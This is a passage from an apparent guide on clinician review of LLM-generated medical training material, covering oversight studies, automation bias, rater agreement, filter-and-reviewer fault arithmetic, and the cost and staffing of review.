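Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues (2025) at Google measured the effect of review more directly in *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*. They adapted AMIE, Google's system for medical consultations, into a version called g-AMIE, which has a rule against giving patients individual advice. g-AMIE interviewed actors by text about 60 medical scenarios. After each interview, it wrote a clinical note and a draft message containing the diagnosis and next steps. An overseeing physician then edited both and decided whether to send the message. Two comparison groups did the same interviews, one of early-career primary care physicians and one of nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

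The 20 overseers had a median of 12 years' experience and had supervised others. They didn't know whether a person or g-AMIE had written each note, and the researchers asked them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Their screen showed the full transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. This layout is a good model for a training gate, with the case replacing the transcript when the item is a new reply.

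Independent physicians rated the notes before and after editing. For g-AMIE, the edits improved the quality of the diagnosis in 4 of the 60 scenarios, made it worse in 13 and left it unchanged in 43. In the comparison groups, edits improved the diagnosis in 12 scenarios for the physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. Overall, Vedadi and colleagues found no statistically significant improvement in the diagnoses or treatment plans after edits.

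One reason may be that g-AMIE's notes started out better than the others, which left less to improve. Many edits only shortened them, for example by deleting the reasoning behind a diagnosis, which the independent raters may have wanted. Vedadi and colleagues add that overseers and raters may have had different readers in mind, such as the patient, the next doctor or the billing department. Neither explanation fully excuses the overseers. The raters approved of the overseer's decision in only half of the g-AMIE scenarios, and their usual objection was that the overseer hadn't made the right edits.

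The overseers did better with invented details, which appeared about as often in g-AMIE's notes as in the human notes. Vedadi and colleagues report that overseers consistently corrected them. This is far better than the result in Biro's simulation, perhaps partly because the overseers had the transcript on the same screen. The study didn't test the effect of the screen separately, and its overseers also had more supervisory experience than most physicians.

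Reviewers should change only what counts as a fault under the standard, because a well-meant rewrite can make a sound item worse. A reviewer who wants to improve a case for teaching reasons can do that as a separate task.

### Whether two experts would agree

Reviewers can only apply a standard consistently if they interpret it the same way, and simulation experts often don't. In *Comparative Outcomes of ChatGPT Versus Faculty-Facilitated Simulation Design by Medical Students*, a pilot study in *PRiMER*, Taniguchi, Myers and colleagues (2026) had three external physicians with simulation expertise rate 10 scenarios for training with a manikin. Student groups had written five of them over several months with faculty guidance, and three second-year students had written the other five with ChatGPT, in an average of 37 minutes each. The raters didn't know which scenarios had been written with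 ChatGPT. They scored 20 items from 1 to 5, including learning objectives, critical actions and the debriefing plan.

Agreement was low across most categories, even though all three raters were experts, used the same published form and had practised on three other scenarios. They had no other training. They scored the ChatGPT scenarios higher for materials and resources, but scores did not differ significantly on the other elements or overall. With five scenarios per group and raters who disagreed this much, the study could easily have missed a real difference in quality.

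Clinicians who rate AI messages agree even less. In *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients’ In-Basket Messages*, 16 primary care physicians rated replies by AI and by health professionals. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and values near 0 mean almost none, their agreement was 0.11 for information quality, 0.094 for communication style and 0.012 for whether the draft was usable, which is close to the judgment made at a review gate. Physicians in the study by Takahashi and colleagues reached only 0.38, even with a structured scale for scoring interviews with a simulated patient.

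Narrower questions probably get more consistent answers. In the g-AMIE project, three raters agreed 80% of the time on whether a line of dialogue contained individual medical advice, across 1,309 lines. But raters can reach a high percentage simply because most lines in a medical interview are plainly not advice. The severity rubric that Fox and colleagues wrote for missing facts provides better evidence. An outside clinician used it to grade 12 findings, and a physician co-author graded 20 others. Their grades matched those already assigned on 25 of the 32 findings and differed by no more than one grade on the rest. Because the two graded different findings, this doesn't show how often they would have agreed with each other.

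A review form for training content should therefore ask specific questions, such as "Does the case give the weekly dose?" and "Does the feedback mention every critical question the student missed?", rather than whether a case is good. Two clinicians can check the answers to these questions against the same page. Some questions can't be made that simple, such as whether a depressed patient is believable. A school should expect disagreement on those and send the item to two readers from the start.

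### Remedies for automation bias

Sharma and colleagues suggest that hospitals require doctors to justify their edits, audit the answers periodically and highlight changes. They didn't run trials of these measures, and the studies above don't compare reviewers with and without any of the remedies below, so the evidence for each is indirect.

Requiring reviewers to justify their decisions is easy, but it can backfire. If only edits need a reason, accepting the draft becomes even easier, and a tired reviewer will accept more. The pathology reviewers explained their edits and discards but not the 108 questions they kept, so there is no record of what they checked in those. It would be better to ask for a short reason, tied to evidence, for every decision. To keep a line about methotrexate, the reviewer could click on the line of the case that supports it. She could still click without thinking,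 but she would at least have to look at the relevant part of the case.

A school can also plant errors by mixing items with known faults into the normal queue. Of the four remedies, only this one also measures the problem, because the school can count how many planted errors each reviewer catches. Reviewers who know about the planted items may also read more carefully. The planted items need to resemble real faults and include omissions, or reviewers will learn to look only for wrong doses. The tool must also block these items from release even if a reviewer approves them, or students could learn the errors. Results accumulate slowly, so a school should pool them across reviewers before drawing conclusions. If a reviewer catches 13 of 20 planted items, her true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 82%.

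Highlighting a suspect sentence saves the reviewer time by showing her where to look. The doctors in Sharma's study found that highlighted changes helped them catch failed instructions, but those highlights marked every change the software had made. A filter highlights only the text it flags as suspect, and a reviewer may assume the rest has been cleared. Highlights also can't mark an omission, because there is no text to highlight. The tool could instead list critical facts beside the output and mark each one as found or not found. When Fox and colleagues ran their fact-by-fact system on commercial notes with a confirmed omission, about three-quarters of its flags named the fact that was actually missing. The reviewer would therefore be looking for the wrong fact about a quarter of the time, so she should check the whole list whichever fact the tool marks.

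In a blind first reading, the reviewer forms her own view before she sees the AI's draft. For example, she might read the case and the student's transcript, then write down the three things the feedback has to mention. This is the most direct way to counter automation bias, since she can't anchor on a text she hasn't read. It might have helped the surgeon who accepted one week instead of two, because he would already have written "two weeks".

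Her own list can have gaps and errors too, though. The ophthalmologists who answered without a draft left things out, and raters marked more of their answers as harmful. The reviewer should check the points that appear only in the draft as well as those that appear only in her list. Blind reading also takes longer, and most flagged items don't justify the extra time. It makes most sense for feedback that affects a student's progress and for new cases involving dangerous drugs, where she could list the expected medicines, doses and allergies from the diagnosis alone before reading the draft.

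## Counting the faults that pass both checks

A review gate stops a fault only if the filter flags it and the reviewer then notices it. Two checks that each seem adequate can therefore be weak in combination, and a school can estimate how weak from five numbers.

Call the number of outputs N and the share of them that are faulty p, the fault rate. The filter has a sensitivity s and a false-alarm rate f, and the reviewer has a catch rate r. The filter flags a share s of the faulty outputs and a share f of the sound ones, so the number of outputs that go to a reviewer is

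N(ps + (1 − p)f)

The reviewer stops a share r of the faulty outputs among these. Everything else that is faulty reaches learners, which comes to

Np(1 − sr)

### A worked example

Suppose a school's simulated patients produce 60,000 live replies in a term, 2% of them faulty, and the filter flags 80% of the faulty replies and 5% of the sound ones. The filter then flags 960 of the 1,200 faulty replies and 2,940 of the 58,800 sound ones. Reviewers get these 3,900 replies, of which about 25% are faulty. This percentage is the filter's precision.

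One-third is a reasonable starting value for r, the share of faulty replies the reviewer catches, because physicians in Biro's simulation of patient messages missed about two-thirds of the planted errors. At that rate, the reviewer stops 320 of the 960 faulty replies and lets 640 through. With the 240 that the filter missed, 880 faulty replies reach learners. If she catches two-thirds, 560 reach them.

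If the filter flagged every fault, 800 would still get through at r = 1/3, because the reviewer approves two-thirds of the faults the filter sends her. This perfect filter would stop 80 more faults than the ordinary one, while keeping the ordinary filter and doubling the reviewer's catch rate would stop 320 more. The two checks together stop a share sr of all faults, which can't exceed the smaller of s and r, so a school should usually spend its money on the weaker check.

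Suppose faults occur independently and a consultation has 27 questions, as in the perioperative study. A student would then encounter at least one fault in about 42% of consultations with no reviewer, 33% with the weaker reviewer and 22% with the better one.

The false-alarm rate doesn't appear in the second formula, but it can affect the result. A reviewer who reads three sound replies for every faulty one may start to expect sound ones, which lowers r. She can also make replies worse by editing them, as some physicians did with g-AMIE's notes. If she introduced a fault into 2% of the 2,940 sound replies, about 59 more faults would reach learners, and the formula would not count them.

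The formula also assumes that students see whatever the reviewer approves. That is true of cases and feedback, and of live replies that the tool stores for reuse or shows in a debriefing. But if a tool immediately replaces every flagged reply in a live conversation, students see none of the 960 flagged faults, whatever the reviewer decides later. They see only the other 240, plus any faults in the replacements. The tool also replaces 2,940 sound replies, so about three-quarters of 27-question consultations would lose at least one good answer.

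### When an output is worth reviewing

Most filters score each output, and the school chooses the score at which the filter flags an output. To choose sensibly, it has to compare the cost of a review with the harm the review is likely to prevent.

Let q be the probability that a particular output is faulty, c the cost of one review and L the harm of one displayed fault, in the same unit as c. Showing the output without review does an average harm of qL. Reviewing it costs c, and the reviewer misses a fault with probability 1 − r, so the total is c + q(1 − r)L. Review is the better choice when

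c + q(1 − r)L < qL

Taking q(1 − r)L from both sides leaves c < qrL, so the school should send an output to review when

q > c/(rL)

If preventing one displayed fault is worth 100 reviews, a perfect reviewer should check every output with more than a 1% chance of being faulty. For a reviewer who catches one-third of faults, the threshold is 3%. A weaker reviewer should get fewer outputs because each of her reviews prevents less harm.

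Several published versions of this rule leave r out. *Act or Escalate?* (2026), on when an LLM should hand a task to a person, weighs only the person's labour against the loss from a wrong action, which amounts to setting r at 1. *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems* (2026) assumes that reviewers are always correct, which it calls a deliberate simplification. A school with an r of one-third that copied either rule would set its threshold at a third of the correct level and fill its queue with reviews that aren't worth doing. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) allows for reviewers' mistakes by adding a fixed chance that an error remains after review. In the rule above, that chance is larger for outputs that were more likely to be faulty before review.

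When reviewers can read only a fixed number of outputs, the school should rank the outputs by expected saving, qrL − c, and start at the top. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), whose test case is environmental, proves a version of this and shows that each extra review saves no more than the one before. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues that priority should depend on whether a reviewer can do anything about the error, as well as on how likely and how serious it is. An odd insulin dose, which a pharmacist can check in a minute, should probably be reviewed before a simulated depressed patient who seems slightly unconvincing. The gain may be small, though, because in that paper's benchmark, ranking by risk alone did almost as well on one of two measures when reviewers could read 20% of the outputs.

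Every minute a busy reviewer spends on one item also delays the others. *Queue & AI* (2026) includes this delay in the calculation along with her salary, so the threshold rises as the queue grows.

### Why the harm of a fault is hard to set

Businesses can put a price on L. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a paper on online content moderation, estimated it from the customers a company would lose through undetected errors. A medical school has no similar figure, because nobody is likely to trace a later error on a ward back to a simulated patient, and the student may have learned the right dose elsewhere by then.

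L also differs between outputs. A wrong live reply misleads one student, while a wrong case can mislead 200. If a fault harms each student equally and a case takes ten times as long to review as a reply, the threshold for the case is 20 times lower, 0.15% instead of 3%. This is a second reason to have a clinician read every new case.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* recommends estimating such quantities or setting them through a documented policy process. One workable method is to ask the course team how many reviews they would pay for to keep one fault of a given kind from reaching a student. If they say 500 for a lethal dose and 10 for a muddled family history, the thresholds at r = 1/3 are 0.6% and 30%.

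Rough answers are often good enough because the same decision holds across a wide range. In the worked example, a flagged reply has about a 25% chance of being faulty and an unflagged one about 0.4%. With r at one-third, reviewing flagged replies is worthwhile if a fault is at least as bad as about 12 reviews, and reviewing unflagged ones is worthwhile only if it is as bad as about 700. Between those figures, the team should review only the flagged replies. A team that considers a lethal dose worse than 700 reviews should have someone read every reply that mentions a dose, or use prepared replies for doses instead of the LLM.

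The rule also needs the probability q, which a filter score doesn't directly provide. An output that scores 6 out of 10 doesn't necessarily have a 40% chance of being faulty. *Act or Escalate?* proves that a consistent bias in the probability estimates, in either direction, raises the expected cost because the system escalates too rarely or too often. The remedy is to group the reviewed outputs by score and calculate what share of each group was faulty.

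### When the filter and the reviewer miss the same faults

The formula for faults reaching learners is exact if the school measures r on the faults its own filter flags. A school is more likely to take r from somewhere else, such as a published study or a test in which reviewers read planted errors of every kind. It then has to assume that the reviewer is equally good at catching the faults the filter flags and the ones it misses.

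Suppose 800 of the 1,200 faults contradict the case and 400 are omissions. The filter flags 95% of the contradictions and 50% of the omissions, and the reviewer catches 45% of the contradictions and 10% of the omissions. Over all 1,200 faults, s is still 80% and r one-third.

| Kind of fault | Faults | Flagged | Stopped by the reviewer | Reaching learners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts the case | 800 | 760 | 342 | 458 |
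| Omits something | 400 | 200 | 20 | 380 |
| Total | 1,200 | 960 | 362 | 838 |

The total is a little better than the 880 that the formula predicts, because the filter mostly sends the reviewer the kind of fault she is better at catching. But 95% of the omissions reach learners, which the total does not show. The threshold rule does worse on omissions because the filter rates them as unlikely to be faulty and so rarely sends them for review.

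Shared misses also increase the number of remaining faults if the tool blocks everything the filter flags and a clinician reads all the rest. The formula for this design is Np(1 − s)(1 − r), which predicts 160 remaining faults. With the two kinds of fault above, 202 would remain.

It is unclear how often filters and clinicians miss the same faults in practice. The physicians in Biro's simulation caught omissions about as often as factual errors, so the 10% in this example may be too harsh. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) compared LLM judges with clinicians on whether medical chatbot answers were complete. In 49% to 77% of the cases where the judge passed an answer that the clinician found incomplete, the judge's explanation did not address what the clinician had noticed. The clinician caught what the judge missed in these cases, but she can't do so if the gate only shows her what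 the judge has flagged. If the faults missed by the filter and the reviewer overlapped as little as possible, 1,040 faults would get through in the worked example.

Models often make the same mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine LLM judges was equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges also shared errors with another type of automatic judge, so passing items from one to the other helped little.

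A filter that works on a different principle helps more. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) planted faults in the records of AI agents carrying out clinical tasks. A majority vote of LLM judges caught 87% of the faults and a rule-based checker caught 71%. Together they caught 97%, which is about what independent errors would give. The benchmark's original grader caught 91%, but it accepted all 38 records in which the researchers had made the agent skip a laboratory check. For a training tool, these results favour pairing an LLM judge with a fixed check against the facts in the case. But if the reviewer still caught one-third, raising s from 87% to 97% would stop only 40 more faults in the worked example.

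### Measured values beside the assumptions

*Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting* (2026), a study of LLM answers to clinical questions, describes the filter that comes closest to catching every unsafe answer. On 120 answers, the main LLM judge flagged every one that most clinicians considered unsafe. But it flagged 44% of all the answers, while the clinicians considered only 6.7% unsafe, so its precision was 15% and its false-alarm rate works out at about 40%. The sensitivity is based on about eight unsafe answers, and in a further set of 72 answers the judge caught seven of eight unsafe ones.

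The table below recalculates the worked example with measured values, including this judge's. Each row changes only the values named in it. The fault rates are the lowest and highest that Li and Lutfi reported for hallucinations in simulated patients. The omission check is the cheaper method that Fox and colleagues tested on clinical notes, and its row treats every fault as an omission.

| Setting | Flagged replies | Precision | Faults reaching learners, r = 1/3 | Faults reaching learners, r = 2/3 |
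|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed values | 3,900 | 25% | 880 | 560 |
| Fault rate of 0.31% | 3,140 | 5% | 136 | 87 |
| Fault rate of 5% | 5,250 | 46% | 2,200 | 1,400 |
| Clinical-answer judge (s = 100%, f = 40%) | 24,720 | 5% | 800 | 400 |
| Omission check (s = 36.9%, f = 6.2%) | 4,088 | 11% | 1,052 | 905 |

The same filter has a precision of 5% or 46% depending on how often the LLM makes mistakes, so a vendor's precision figure means little without the fault rate. A better LLM reduces faults much more than it shortens the reviewer's queue. In the table, cutting the fault rate from 5% to 0.31% removes about 94% of the faults but only about 40% of the flagged replies. The school has to measure the fault rate, p, on ordinary output. *Jev-LiteMAS* (2026), which applies the same arithmetic to a screening step between AI models, warns that a test set with planted errors cannot supply this rate,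 because the tester decided how many errors to plant.

Precision was much higher in *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (Proniakin, Fajardo and colleagues, 2025). Its system, MedMistake, used LLM judges to score conversations between an LLM doctor and an LLM patient. It then turned the low scores into descriptions of 7,010 mistakes and wrote a short scenario to provoke each one. GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated 3,390 of the mistakes. Medical experts reviewed 299 of those and confirmed 211, or about 71%.

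The mistakes were made by an LLM doctor, so the result applies better to AI feedback than to a simulated patient's replies. The figure could also underestimate or overestimate the judges' precision. Experts rejected an item if either the mistake or its scenario was invalid, so they may have rejected some real mistakes because the scenario was badly written. But the experts could see the judges' risk rating, which might have encouraged them to agree, and they saw only mistakes that a second model had repeated. The assumed filter would also reach 71% precision if about 13% of outputs were faulty, which is plausible for an LLM doctor in long consultations. The study does not estimate sensitivity, because the experts checked only mistakes the AI had found.

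Precision also depends on what the reviewer counts as a hit. In *Learning When to Trust Medical Knowledge*, Zhang, Zeng and Xin (2026) used an automatic gate to select subtly wrong medical texts, which they needed to test whether AI systems would be misled. A medically trained reviewer, blind to the gate's votes, scored 196 accepted texts from 0 to 2 on plausibility, subtlety and support for a wrong answer. The gate's precision was 93.9% if a text had to score at least 1 on all three, and 33.2% if it had to score 2 on all three.

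Most of that gap comes from the requirement that a fault be subtle, which a training gate doesn't need because obvious faults count too. So 33.2% isn't a pessimistic forecast for a medical school, but the gap shows that the same gate, reviewer and texts can give figures almost three times apart. The fault rate also depends on the standard used, as in the perioperative study, so a school has to use one definition of a fault for all five numbers. Otherwise, the formulas will combine figures that aren't comparable.

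*MedGame* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on what expert review adds. Its system turns written cases into interactive stories in which students make decisions. Three experts with medical doctorates marked the passages that needed changing in 10 low-scoring drafts from each of two models, an average of 8.3 per draft for Gemini-3-Pro. After the researchers applied all the revisions, the average medical accuracy score rose from 6.40 to 8.07 out of 10 for Gemini's drafts and from 6.20 to 7.87 for those from a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.5-27B.

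This looks much better than the edits to g-AMIE's notes, perhaps because these drafts were poor to begin with. However, only GPT-5.2 scored the revised drafts. It had agreed well with the experts on 50 other drafts (a correlation of 0.81), but if it tends to miss omissions, it would also have missed the ones the experts left. Some of the rise could also be chance, because Wu and colleagues picked drafts with low scores. Gemini's average accuracy score was the same after half of the revisions as after a quarter, and two of the score's three components fell slightly, which suggests that a half-finished review can leave a case inconsistent. These results can't be used to calculate r, because a rise in an average score doesn't show how many faults the experts missed.

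Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, claim that human reviewers found clinically relevant failures that automated scoring had missed. They tested 11 LLMs on 690 medical scenarios, many altered to provoke errors. GPT-5 scored the answers, and human reviewers checked 760 of them (about 10%): all the high-risk answers, all those where GPT-5 and the scoring rubric disagreed, and a random sample of routine ones. Most corrections concerned suicidal thoughts, chest pain and drug interactions, where GPT-5 gave too much credit to answers whose sympathetic wording hid a missing safety step. Reviewers also noticed models changing their recommendations when only the patient's demographic details had changed.

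The claim is believable and fits the other evidence that LLM judges overlook omissions, but it doesn't help much with the arithmetic. Feier and colleagues describe the share of scores that clinicians changed as substantial but give no count, and they don't report the random sample separately. A count from all 760 answers would probably overstate how often the judge fails, because most of the selection favoured difficult answers. GPT-5 was also one of the models under test, so it graded its own work, and the researchers all work for John Snow Labs, which sells healthcare AI. The clinicians' decisions were final, so the study can't show what they missed either. To get a usable value of s, a school needs clinicians to read a random sample of the outputs its filter passed and to keep those results separate from the rest.

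## Costing and staffing the review

Most of the cost of a review gate is clinicians' time, and AI saves much less time on reviewing than on writing. Law, So and colleagues (2025), in *AI versus human-generated multiple-choice questions for medical education*, recorded the hours spent on two sets of 100 questions for an emergency medicine exam in Hong Kong. GPT-4o wrote one set and a panel of 26 experts wrote the other. Six specialists reviewed both sets, first separately and then together, and met again to approve the revised questions.

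| Stage | AI-written set (person-hours) | Human-written set (person-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Planning and prompts | 2.5 | 2 |
| Writing | 2 | 71 |
| Review | 15 | 17 |
| Corrections | 4 | 5 |
| Editing | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 24.5 | 96 |

Using AI cut the total person-time for writing and reviewing questions by three-quarters, but nearly all of the saving came from writing. Review's share of the work rose from 18% to 61%. Review took 9 person-minutes per AI question and 10.2 per human-written one, so if all six reviewers read every question, each spent about a minute and a half on an AI question. They found six factual errors in the AI set, or one for every two and a half hours of review, though they also caught questions that were irrelevant, duplicated or at the wrong level.

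Review time barely fell because someone has to read each question, whether a person or AI wrote it. This matters most to a school that uses AI to produce more material. If every stage grew in proportion, the 96 hours that used to produce 100 questions would now produce about 390, and the specialists would spend 59 hours on review instead of 17.

### Which published savings include review

*Artificial intelligence-assisted feedback in pharmacology education* (Stephenson, Morrigan and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest measurement for a training tool, because lecturers checked the AI's feedback before students saw it. Twenty students on a UK course for physician associates, who work under a doctor's supervision, each answered four short pharmacology questions. A customised GPT model wrote feedback in 34 seconds per student, while a lecturer working by hand took 508 seconds.

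Stephenson and colleagues describe this as a 15-fold reduction, but that figure leaves out the review, which took another 56 minutes for the 20 files, or 2.8 minutes each. With review included, the AI route took 67 minutes and marking by hand would have taken 169, a reduction of about 2.5-fold. The review was worth doing because the reviewer amended eight of the 20 files, four of them for major errors such as a missing side effect or contraindication. This works out to 14 minutes of review per major error found. However, only one lecturer did the timing, and the study doesn't show how many errors the review missed.

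Basil, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *A scoping review of the use of generative artificial intelligence tools*, report that AI cut the time for drafting clinical assessment scenarios from 1,190 person-minutes to 576, and the cost from £1,530 to £652. Their figures come from a 2024 paper by Lam and colleagues in *Medical Teacher*. Basil, Ahmed and colleagues don't state whether the drafting time includes an expert's check. If the check is excluded, the real saving is smaller than the figures suggest.

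In *From prompt to platform*, Barra, Rodella and colleagues (2025) describe a system at a simulation centre in Novara, Italy, in which several AI models each write part of a training scenario. They estimate that it cuts development time by 70–80%, but call the figure preliminary and give no data for it. They consider expert review essential, but don't say whether the estimate accounts for the time it takes.

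The citation for a University of Toronto pilot that reportedly saved 73% leads to Sumpter's *Automated Generation of High-Quality Medical Simulation Scenarios Through Integration of Semi-Structured Data* (2024). Sumpter works at a hospital in London, Ontario, and the paper's abstract reports a "significant reduction" without a percentage, so a school shouldn't budget on the 73%.

A percentage saving also means little without the original preparation time. Barra and colleagues quote 24 hours of preparation for a scenario that lasts 10 to 20 minutes, while educators told Sumpter that preparing a scenario takes from one hour to more than eight. Saving 75% would free 18 hours of the 24, but only 45 minutes if preparation takes one hour, and an hour of expert review would more than use that up. *AI-Driven Objective Structured Clinical Examination Generation in Digital Health Education* cites a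 study in which AI cut development time by 2.6 hours.

Estimates for exam questions vary even more. Magzoub, Zafar and colleagues (2025), in *Ten tips to harnessing generative AI for high-quality MCQS in medical education*, cite 24 hours and $1,500 to $2,500 for one high-quality question. The human-written questions in Hong Kong took just under an hour each. The higher estimate probably includes more work to establish that a question is valid and reliable.

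Aquifer's *AI-Powered Feedback*, a web page from a provider of virtual patient cases, estimates that an educator might take 15–20 minutes to review a student's work on a case and write feedback, compared with 10–20 seconds for the AI. That estimate is for doing the job by hand, not for checking what the AI wrote, so it doesn't help in staffing a gate. The page's volume figure is more useful. Aquifer's system has delivered more than 650,000 pieces of feedback since June 2023, and a clinician who spent one minute on each would need over 10,800 hours, or about six years of full-time work.

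| Source | Work timed | With AI | By hand | Does the AI figure include review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law and colleagues | 100 exam questions | 24.5 hours | 96 hours | Yes, 15 hours |
| Stephenson and colleagues | Feedback for 20 students | 67 minutes | 169 minutes | Yes, 56 minutes |
| Basil and colleagues, citing Lam and colleagues | Clinical assessment scenarios | 576 minutes | 1,190 minutes | Not stated |
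| Barra and colleagues | Simulation scenarios | 70–80% less time | Often-quoted 24 hours | Not stated |
| Aquifer | Feedback on one case | 10–20 seconds | 15–20 minutes | No |

Students in the *PRiMER* pilot took 37 minutes per scenario with ChatGPT, but that time included drafting, so it can't be used to budget for review.

### What an hour costs

Lam and colleagues' figures work out to about £68 an hour for the AI route (£652 for 576 minutes) and about £77 an hour for the traditional route (£1,530 for 1,190 minutes). The gap may mean that cheaper staff did more of the work on the AI route. The examples below use £70 an hour.

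A school should replace this figure with what it pays the grade of clinician who will do the reviewing, including employer pension and tax contributions. Even that will be too low if someone else has to cover a specialist's clinic during the review.

### The cost of a term

In the worked example, the filter flagged 3,900 of the 60,000 live replies in a term. At two minutes each, reviewing them takes 130 hours and costs £9,100. Reading all 60,000 would take 2,000 hours and cost £140,000.

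The 130-hour estimate assumes two minutes per flagged reply. The nearest measured figure is Stephenson's 2.8 minutes, which would raise the total to 182 hours. A live reply is shorter than a feedback file, but the reviewer still has to open the case and find the student's question. The safeguards would increase the 130 hours to about 150 if a second clinician reads 10% of the flagged replies and planted errors add another 5% to the queue.

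If reviewers catch one-third of the faults in the replies they read, they stop 320 in those 130 hours, which works out at 24 minutes, or about £28, per fault. Reading the 56,100 unflagged replies as well would take another 1,870 hours and stop about 80 more faults, at 23 hours or £1,600 each. A course team may find it easier to judge whether stopping a fault is worth £28 or £1,600 than to decide how many reviews it is worth.

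These figures could make fast reviewing look cheaper than it is. If a reviewer who took four minutes per item caught two-thirds of the faults instead of one-third, the review would take 260 hours and stop 640 faults, which is still 24 minutes per fault. A school that halves the time per item to save money may stop fewer faults without reducing the cost of stopping each one. A school can use its planted errors to measure how much the catch rate depends on time.

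The software costs less than the people. Fox and colleagues' cheaper omission check costs 4.6 cents per note. At that rate, checking 60,000 replies would cost about $2,760, though short replies should cost less.

Reviewing the feedback students get after each encounter needs its own budget. If the 60,000 replies come from 2,000 encounters of 30 replies each, there are also 2,000 sets of feedback, which would take 93 hours to review at 2.8 minutes each. Comments on empathy or judgement take longer to check because the reviewer has to read the conversation. The physicians who scored interviews for Takahashi and colleagues needed just over 10 minutes per transcript. At 10 minutes each, reviewing all the feedback would take 333 hours and cost about £23,000. Limiting expert review to the comments that need judgement would therefore save more than any change to the filter for live replies.

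### Why live review doesn't scale

The estimate of 130 hours applies when reviewers work through the flags after the sessions. Reviewing replies while students wait is much harder to staff. If 25 students each receive three replies a minute, the LLM writes 75 replies a minute. A filter that flags 6.5% of them, as in the worked example, sends reviewers about 4.9 a minute. At two minutes each, that would keep 9.75 reviewers busy without a break.

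Ten reviewers can keep up with the average rate of flags, but flags arrive unevenly. In a quiet minute some reviewers have nothing to do, and they can't save that time for later. When several flags arrive together, a queue forms and shrinks only as fast as the reviewers' spare capacity allows. With ten reviewers, that spare capacity is a quarter of one person's time, enough to clear one extra flag every eight minutes. A burst of ten extra flags would take 80 minutes to clear, and the class would probably be over by then. With 12 reviewers, it would take about nine minutes.

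The simplest version of the mathematics has one reviewer, flags that arrive at random and reviews of varying length. If she is busy for a share u of her time and a review takes t minutes on average, a new flag waits on average

tu/(1 − u)

minutes before she starts on it. With two-minute reviews, the wait is 2 minutes when she is busy half the time, 8 minutes at 80%, 18 at 90% and 38 at 95%. It climbs so steeply because 1 − u, her spare time, is on the bottom of the fraction, and going from 90% to 95% busy halves it.

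Waits are shorter when several reviewers share one queue, because a flag waits only if all of them are busy. Erlang C, a standard formula used in call centres, gives the following waits for the class of 25.

| Reviewers on duty | Share of time busy | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 98% | 7.3 minutes |
| 11 | 89% | 1 minute |
| 12 | 81% | 21 seconds |
| 13 | 75% | 9 seconds |
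| 15 | 65% | 2 seconds |

Adding an eleventh reviewer shortens the queue far more than adding a fifteenth. But even with 15 reviewers, each review takes two minutes, and trainees on the simulated helpline complained about replies that took 15 to 25 seconds. Each student would encounter a flag about once every five minutes of conversation, so a 20-minute interview would stop about four times. The table somewhat overstates the queue, since waiting students don't ask questions and so don't create flags. But the queue is shorter only because those students are idle.

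Twelve clinicians for 25 students would cost £840 an hour, and at that ratio each clinician could play the patient for two students instead. Live review makes sense on a much smaller scale. One student creates enough flags to keep a clinician busy about 39% of the time, so one clinician can supervise a single interview with a patient who discloses suicidal thoughts. Two students at once would keep the clinician busy 78% of the time, and the waits would be long.

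Reviewing after the session removes the two-minute pause, but the workload is still uneven. Suppose half of a 12-week term's practice happens in the last three weeks, before an exam. The flags would then take about 22 hours a week to review, up from about 7 earlier in the term. A reviewer with a steady 11 hours a week would have spare time for nine weeks, then finish the term with 32 hours of unread flags, about three weeks' work. Students would get those corrections after the exam. The school needs to schedule extra reviewers for the last three weeks or ask students to practise earlier.

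Matching flags to specialists makes queues longer. If ten reviewers were busy 97.5% of the time, the average wait would be 78 minutes with separate queues and 7.3 minutes with one shared queue. A school should therefore reserve flags for pharmacists and psychiatrists only when their expertise is needed, and let any qualified reviewer take the rest.

### Reusing approved cases

Schools can save the most time by approving each case once and reusing it. Approving 40 cases at an hour each takes 40 hours and costs £2,800, or 1.2 minutes of review per encounter if those cases serve all 2,000 encounters. A tool that wrote a new case for every encounter would need 2,000 hours of approval, as much time as reading every live reply.

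Small sets of cases are normal. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 21 studies of AI patients in assessment, which used between 1 and 25 cases each. In 14 of the studies, clinicians or other experts wrote, adapted or reviewed the cases. One module can also serve a whole class. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI–Assisted Progressive-Disclosure Case-Based Learning for Clinical Reasoning in Occupational Medicine*, taught 114 students with an AI-assisted case about lead poisoning, revealed in four stages. Students never used the model directly, so there were no live replies to review.

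But an estimate of one hour per case may be too low. Every AI draft in Su's study needed correction, and three specialists reviewed all the content. If three reviewers each spent an hour per case, 40 cases would take 120 reviewer hours, nearly as many as reviewing the flagged replies.

*Pedagogical Efficacy of LLM-Generated Synthetic Data Versus Real-World Clinical Records* describes an even more expensive rule. In this surgical teaching trial, three full professors independently reviewed each AI-written case against the real one it was modelled on, and all three had to approve the pair. The researchers regenerated failed cases instead of editing them. If each professor independently approved 80% of cases, about half would pass all three, so an accepted case would take about six readings on average. Editing a nearly sound case is usually cheaper than regenerating it, and the editor can see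 what changed.

Reuse reduces variety, and students can pass the answers on. Su and colleagues had students sign an agreement not to share the case's structure or misleading clues, which may be enough for one week of teaching but offers poor protection for an exam that runs every year. The 40 hours also don't cover checking the LLM's improvised replies, so they reduce the need to review flagged replies but don't eliminate it.

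### Other ways to stretch capacity

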